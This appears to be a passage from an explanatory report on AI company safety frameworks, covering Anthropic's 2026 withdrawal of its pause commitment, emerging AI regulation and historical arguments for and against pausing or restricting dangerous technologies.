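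Anthropic is the only one of these companies that publishes redlines, which are copies of a document with every edit marked. By the time of the study, it had published them for five revisions, but not for its largest, version 3.0 of February 2026. That revision contained 86 material changes, and the company's account of them left out 27 entirely.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying releases whenever it could build models faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. In October 2024 it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until the safeguards were ready. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account, which described the new policy as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic kept a narrower promise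 to pause training if a model needed ASL-3 security that was not yet in place, but dropped it on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reason as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful companies could no longer carry out safety research. This is much the same reasoning as in the race model, but it comes from one of the competitors. The policy still lists the precautions that Anthropic thinks the whole industry needs, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An executive told Time that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

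Anthropic also gave more practical reasons. Its ambiguous test results had not persuaded other companies or governments to act, Washington had turned against regulation, and the highest levels of security might be impossible for any company to reach alone.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections, publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and set public safety goals that are explicitly not hard commitments. It would still delay development in two situations:

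- It has a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.
- Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe, and Anthropic's own precautions are not yet as good.

The first situation is unlikely to arise soon, because Anthropic's rivals are only weeks or months behind. The second requires Anthropic to know how careful its rivals are, and the company admits in its policy that it will often lack the information to tell.

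Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of them now thought AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. It had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he conceded that readers could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

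Karnofsky is right about the text. Williams and Freund trace the exception to a footnote in the 2023 policy, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened this to any rival about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent precautions. But they add that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding.

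Williams and Freund disliked the 2026 change at first because it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and may encourage other companies to weaken their own promises. They came to see it more favourably, reasoning that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. That is a good defence of the new policy, but it reflects poorly on the old one, because Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had required a pause. The company acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

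The softer commitments have had some effect. Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, although Anthropic judged the result itself. Anthropic has also issued four more versions of the policy since February, with the changes marked.

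Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic stated that it had met a more serious threshold, for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Anthropic had already revised the threshold by August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). In version 3.0 the planned response was more security research, full records of the company's AI development and outside review of its risk report. It included a pause only if Anthropic had a clear lead, or if its rivals could all make a strong case for safety and Anthropic's own precautions fell short of theirs.

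### Clauses about rivals

Other companies have exceptions like Anthropic's. The second version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Zhu notes that the previous version had no such provision.

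These clauses make some sense, because withholding a capability achieves little once anyone can get it elsewhere. But they allow one careless developer to lower the standard for everyone else. They also let a company decide whether a rival's safeguards are good enough, when it stands to gain by finding them inadequate.

### The normalisation of deviance

Barkett and colleagues attributed the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety rule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's rockets on earlier flights, and each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers warned that the seals might fail in the cold, but by then they had to prove that the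 launch was unsafe. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died.

Barkett and colleagues identify four causes, and argue that all four are present at AI companies:

- Pressure to produce, as when Boeing was competing with Airbus.
- False assurance. Each model released without a catastrophe seems to confirm that the tests were good enough, so it becomes harder to argue for stricter ones.
- Structural secrecy. Safety researchers and the managers who approve releases work in separate parts of the company, and warnings may not get from one to the other.
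- Weak independent oversight. Most of the expertise needed to judge a model is inside the companies that build such models.

A framework should help against this, because it sets the standard before anyone is under pressure to release a particular model. But a company that can rewrite its framework may lower the standard without violating the framework.

Zhu's study partly tests one of these causes, structural secrecy. If it alone explained the gaps in companies' accounts, changelog writers would miss whatever they had not been working on, whether a commitment had become weaker or stronger. Companies were vaguer about weakenings, which Zhu thinks better fits the theory that organisations advertise what they add and say less about what they loosen. The evidence for this is modest, since the difference almost disappears on the more lenient measure. Neither theory explains Anthropic's decision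 to drop its pause, which it announced and defended at length. Normalised deviance fits the many small changes better.

### From private promises to public rules

Governments have started to turn parts of these frameworks into law. The measures differ mainly in how much they leave to the companies.

| Measure | What it requires | Who can enforce it | What remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice of July 2025 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce severe risks. Those who sign the code must have a framework before they release a model | The European Commission's AI Office, with fines | Signing the code, since a company may show that it complies in another way |
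| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's attorney general, with civil penalties | Where to set the thresholds and which precautions to promise |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Federal agencies must set up a scheme for testing advanced models before release | Nobody, as far as companies are concerned | Whether a company takes part |
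| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | A company must stop supplying a model that the government restricts | The Commerce Department | Nothing, once the department acts |

The European code is the most detailed about what a framework must contain. Zhang and colleagues explain that signatories have to divide severe risks into tiers based on what models can do, include at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when models might reach it. Signatories also have two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

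California's SB 53 makes a company's promise enforceable until the company rewrites its framework, which it can do if it publishes the new text and a justification within thirty days. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause eight weeks after the law took effect. It also handles its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so the law may not cover the promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 lets each company write its own standard, unlike the biologists' rules that the National Institutes of Health enforced in 1976, which applied equally to every laboratory with a grant.

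Zhu proposes that the law should require developers to list every material change and its direction. The European code and SB 53 already require developers to explain revisions, but a general explanation is enough. Companies failed to identify 60 per cent of changes in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 per cent in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect, but they give no sign of improvement.

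The American federal government chose a voluntary scheme. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes the June order as an attempt to promote innovation, reduce regulation and strengthen security. A draft proposed that the government see new models 90 days before release. The signed order reduced this to 30 days after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). In early August the White House went over the finished scheme with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, reports that the scheme's threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot check which models it is meant to cover.

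On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to a licensing system, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. A company deciding whether to join the voluntary scheme now has to consider what might happen if it refuses.

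On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

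Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that if Anthropic really faced a collective action problem, it should push harder for regulation. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and limit the pace of AI development. Such a law would weaken Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause, at least with respect to American rivals, because they would have to slow down too. Anthropic has already begun working with outside evaluators and has promised them access like that of its own employees. This is a step towards the independent oversight that Barkett and colleagues recommend, but they want evaluators whose access does not depend on the developer's cooperation, and Anthropic chose to let its evaluators in.

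## What are the arguments for and against pausing or restricting a technology?

Amodei's proposed law would slow every AI company in the United States at once. Supporters of such limits usually argue that some mistakes are permanent, and opponents that someone else will go ahead anyway. Both arguments are sound for some technologies and weak for others, depending on premises that people often leave unstated.

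### When a mistake is permanent

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, had a dozen or two rabbits sent from England to Australia. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm and would give him something to hunt. They bred until they had destroyed large areas of farmland, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) recount in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Austin could have waited a year and still imported rabbits, but nobody could get them back once they were loose.

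The argument from irreversible harm assumes that going ahead with a technology can't be undone but waiting can. If so, someone who is unsure should wait. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI apply this argument to superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry guards against risks hundreds of times less likely.

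But a pause that changes nothing only postpones the risk. Suppose the chance of disaster is *p* if developers go ahead now and *q* if they go ahead after a pause. If *L* is the harm a disaster would do and *D* is the harm done by the delay, the pause is worthwhile when (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *D*. Cutting the risk from 10 per cent to 9 reduces the expected harm by a hundredth of *L*, which for extinction is still an enormous amount. If the risk stays at 10 per cent, the only benefit is the extra time before a possible disaster. Waiting can also do permanent harm. People may die before a cure arrives, and a country may lose its freedom for good if its government abuses the powers it needs to enforce the pause.

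The case for a pause therefore also depends on people using the time to reduce the danger. The biologists' moratorium of 1974 was to end with a meeting, and an agency was waiting to adopt the results. American officials, however, halted virus research before they had written the rules for resuming it. Critics of an AI pause add that safety researchers need advanced models to study. Scher and colleagues fairly reply that developers have not yet solved much easier problems with the models they already have, such as stopping people from tricking them into giving answers the developers tried to block. But some dangers may appear only in more capable models, and researchers could not study those dangers directly during a pause.

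### Information hazards

Some arguments for restraint concern knowledge rather than products. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information may be detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or a general idea, such as using fission to power a bomb. A competent physicist who hears that idea can work out much of the rest, and learning that somebody has built such a bomb removes any doubt that it is possible.

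Drawing attention to information can be hazardous even when the information is already public. An attacker has many possible ways to do harm and has to search for a good one. If experts publicly concentrate on defending against viruses, they suggest that viruses are a promising weapon. The fact that information is already online is therefore a weaker reason to publish it than it seems.

The case for withholding information depends on the assumption that dangerous people lack it, could use it, and would not soon get it another way. Bostrom himself writes that in many cases the right response to an information hazard is to do nothing, because the benefits of knowledge are so large and ignorance has its own dangers. Suppression can also backfire. When the British government tried to ban the memoir *Spycatcher* in the 1980s, it made a rather dull book a bestseller. And restrictions have often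 served the people who administer them. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that insiders get much of their power from access to secrets and so tend to see publication as a threat.

One milder option than censorship, which Bostrom suggests, is for a funder to put less money into a line of research. This doesn't require anyone to keep a secret.

### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the one most optimistic about it decides for all of them, so groups take harmful steps too often. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

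Suppose five laboratories each know how to make a dangerous virus, and publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each laboratory considers the question carefully and in good faith but has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging publication safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one publishes. With *N* laboratories and an error rate of *p*, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For twenty laboratories with the same 10 per cent error rate, it is 88 per cent.

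The figure is lower if the laboratories tend to make the same mistakes. If all five rely on the same study, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance of release falls to 10 per cent. The chance also depends on the size of the harm. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each actor's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error. When the harm is about as large as a typical error, there is a roughly even chance that at least one of four actors will go ahead. When it is three times as large, the chance is less than 1 per cent even with five actors. The curse is therefore worst for steps whose harm is small compared with people's uncertainty about it. Experts' estimates of the danger from AI are very far apart, so the curse may be strong there even if the harm is large.

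Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The actors can pool their evidence, although that may be impossible if the evidence is itself hazardous. They can discount their own optimism, as a sensible bidder does at an auction. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winning bidder may have paid too much in the view of everyone else in the room. Or the actors can defer to a law, a custom or a vote, regardless of their private views. In the example, a majority vote would release the method only if at least three laboratories were wrong, which has a probability of under 1 per cent.

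When several laboratories must decide whether to take a step, a vote is much better than giving each one a veto. If any one of five laboratories could block a beneficial step, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, they would block it 41 per cent of the time. International agreements to pause have the same weakness, because one government that thinks the pause is a mistake can undermine it for the rest.

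The most serious objection is that progress often depends on people who ignore the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, the former missile-gap analyst, later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks who were right more readily than those who were wrong. They also suggest giving outsiders a vote, and outsiders might well have supported Ellsberg.

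Who gets to vote also matters for AI. If only the companies able to build a dangerous model could vote, everyone who had declined to build one because they thought it too dangerous would be excluded.

### When publication helps defenders

A published discovery may help attackers, defenders or both. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that determine which side gains more. For attackers, the factors are whether they would have made the discovery anyway and whether they can use it. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but could not have found it themselves. For defenders, the factors are whether they already knew of the discovery, how many more people will start looking for a solution, whether a solution exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

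The case for openness is strongest for software flaws, because attackers can often find them unaided, a programmer can usually write a fix within weeks, and automatic updates can deliver it. The case is weaker for physical locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. The case is weaker still for nuclear engineering, because knowing how to build a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better shelter from a nuclear attack.

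Shevlane and Dafoe think the weaknesses AI exploits are often hard to fix, more like flaws in locks than flaws in software. Criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which no software update can change. Defenders can build detectors for such fakes, but attackers can train their systems to evade them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories, so a paper might still be worth publishing even if it reduces security.

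They also reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good rule for setting a norm, but it doesn't protect a laboratory that follows it when others do not.

Models that find software flaws complicate Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison. Openness about such flaws usually favours defenders, but Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of them, faster than people could repair them, so defenders needed a head start. Shevlane and Dafoe's account allows for this, since the balance between attackers and defenders depends on who gets the knowledge and when.

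Secrecy can also make the people it is supposed to protect less secure. American export limits on encryption led engineers to write weak "export-grade" options into technical standards. According to Vermeer, this left security holes that people were still finding decades later, including some found in 2023 in a radio standard that public safety organisations use around the world.

### What a limit costs

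The most common argument against a pause is that rivals will continue. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its own pause. Scher and colleagues accept much of this argument. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It might take only three months, judging by the open-weight models of December 2026.

The argument assumes that a rival's speed does not depend on the leader's. Bostrom questions this for military research. If a country can keep its secrets for only about one generation of weapons, inventing new generations faster may not lengthen its lead, and both sides reach more destructive weapons sooner. A leader might do better to advance as slowly as it can while staying safely ahead. This works only for a leader with some margin, which no AI company now has.

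Another objection is that restricting one input may lead to a sudden jump in capability later. For example, a government might cap the computing power that developers can use for training while better methods halve the amount needed each year. After four years, the permitted amount would achieve what once took sixteen times as much. If factories had also kept producing chips, developers could combine the better methods with far more chips as soon as the cap ended. People would then face a change all at once that they might otherwise have adjusted to in stages.

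*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts lower the cap on training compute as methods improve. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on those methods. Regulators could lift a cap gradually. These measures would make a sudden jump in capabilities less likely, but they turn a simple limit on large training runs into a much wider system of control.

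Delay also does harm even when nothing goes wrong. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed halt, which might last decades, would mean forgoing useful AI, though people could keep using existing models. A delay of decades would be too long for someone with a disease that better AI might have helped to cure. How much this should count again depends on *p* − *q*, and people who put the danger from AI near zero have no reason to accept any delay.

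Finally, limits can entrench whoever is ahead. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch plan as an attempt to preserve the American nuclear monopoly. Scher and colleagues' treaty would start with only the United States and China on its executive council, and other countries could reasonably suspect those two countries' motives. But the effect depends on where the limit is set, because a cap at the leader's current level stops only the leader and lets everyone else catch up.

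### The letter of March 2023

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. It called for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. If they did not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue.

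Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also signed. The total eventually passed 31,000.

The letter's opponents also disagreed with one another. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, called the proposal a terrible idea, and he and Yann LeCun argued that it would hold back valuable work. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors, whose paper the letter cites, objected that the letter focused on imagined future minds and neglected the harm companies were already doing.

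No leading laboratory paused. Vermeer writes that the proposal was "promptly ignored", even by many of its signatories, and Musk founded an AI company, xAI, within months. Governments did not step in either. The British government promised in a paper published that same week to avoid "heavy-handed legislation", according to GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023).

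The letter had practical problems apart from competition. It called for a verifiable pause but did not specify who would verify it or how. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders could not tell exactly where the limit lay. Six months was also short for the work the letter listed. After Asilomar, American officials took sixteen months to issue full guidelines for recombinant DNA, even though they began with a draft the scientists had already agreed on.

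### The statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute's next major appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, was shorter and asked for much more. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep control of the result, and until the public strongly supports it. The prohibition has no time limit. It would apply to something nobody has built yet, so companies could have signed the statement without withdrawing a product.

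Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the call's launch on 22 October. Other signatories included Bengio, Wozniak, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. At least 71,000 people have since signed.

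The Institute also published a poll, which Hardin (2026) describes in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Of the Americans polled, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The poll does not support his conclusion, because someone can want regulation and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

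The statement's main opponents are the companies whose declared aim is to build superintelligence. It also leaves its hardest terms undefined. Nobody has said how many scientists make a broad consensus, who would count them, or whether a stubborn minority could keep the ban in force indefinitely. Russell described it as only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban or moratorium in the usual sense, but its text uses the word "prohibition". Six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, which contains no prohibitions.

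### The proposals of 2026 and how to verify a pause

Two of the main proposals of 2026 add details that earlier appeals left out. Amodei's proposal, only weeks old, is for a law that would limit the pace of development in one country. Opponents can object that Chinese companies would be free to continue. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, to halt progress towards superintelligence everywhere. They concede that the political will does not exist, that the treaty would give up the American lead, and that inspections might expose secrets.

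Their treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single calculations. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ceiling is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations.

Verification would rely on tracking chips, because training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones that few companies can make. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors at those sites would check whether the chips were running existing models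 or training new ones.

Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, propose building some of the controls into the chips. For example, a chip might stop working without a current licence, or connect only to a fixed group of other chips. They acknowledge that not all of this technology is ready.

Some older treaties had inspections just as intrusive. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the START I treaty let American and Soviet inspectors stay around the clock at some of each other's facilities. But in 2022 Russia stopped admitting inspectors under a later treaty. And an Iranian opposition group, not the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. Inspectors are good at watching sites they know about, but much would depend on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers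 to find the others.

Research on better training methods would be far harder to police, since it leaves no equipment to count. The treaty also could not recall powerful models that people have already downloaded.

### What history can and cannot settle

Both sides cite past cases. The 2023 letter states that society has paused other dangerous technologies, and a footnote lists human cloning, changes to the human germline (DNA that children inherit), gain-of-function research and eugenics. Two of these are poor precedents. American pauses on gain-of-function research have repeatedly lapsed, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose DNA he had edited. Vermeer notes that other researchers knew about the experiment and did not stop it. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison, so the rule was enforced, but only after the babies were born.

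The most popular comparison is with nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use it, on subjects from the discovery of fission to the safety rules for power stations. Critics point out that AI is software with thousands of civilian uses, that private companies build it, and that no event like Hiroshima has united opinion about its dangers. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, which some strategists have adapted into a theory that states will threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. It also provides cautionary examples of failed plans, like Baruch's, and makes radical ideas respectable, since American officials once seriously proposed international ownership of the whole nuclear industry.

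These uses help people think of policies, but none of them shows that a policy would work. Hatz also included only works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, so the people who wrote them presumably already believed that it had some to offer. Even they disagree about what the lessons are. Grace found that Szilard's secrecy had limited success, while Ord concluded from Soviet spying that secrets leak too fast for anyone to put off safety research until the last moment. Zaidi and Dafoe, in another of the 43 works, argued that secrecy damages decision-making and trust.

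Vermeer takes a more disciplined approach and asks what AI would have to be like for each older model to fit.

| If AI proves to be | The closest model is |
|---|---|
| Very dangerous, costly to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can track | Nuclear technology, with an international agency like the IAEA |
| Of little danger | The internet, with standards set mostly by private bodies |
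| Dangerous but cheap to build | Genetic engineering, with rules that researchers and trusted public bodies agree on |

He also cites encryption as a warning about the last case, because governments that tried to control this cheap software harmed their own industry and security and still failed to keep it from determined users.

In 2026 a single AI model can fit more than one row. While a company is training it, the model depends on thousands of chips that inspectors could count, as in the nuclear case. Once the company releases the weights, anyone can copy them, making the model more like encryption software. Vermeer's reasoning implies that a limit on training is much more likely to succeed than a limit on copying. He also thought in 2024 that an AI moratorium would probably fail without agreement on the risks, though a serious accident might change that.

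A single vivid case can support almost any conclusion, so some researchers have collected many. Katja Grace and the legal scholar Matthijs Maas have each listed technologies that people might have pursued but held back from. Grace's examples include human cloning and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Such lists show that people sometimes give up useful technologies. They cannot show how often restraint works, because that also depends on how many attempts at restraint failed.

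Well-known cases are an unreliable guide to how often restricting a technology works. Successes are easy to overlook because a weapon that nobody built leaves little for historians to write about, whereas the atomic bomb is famous. But some apparent successes may also be technologies that few people wanted. A fair test would start with every technology that somebody tried to restrict, whatever happened afterwards, including obscure cases such as the flechette, which governments never banned but the United States gave up anyway.
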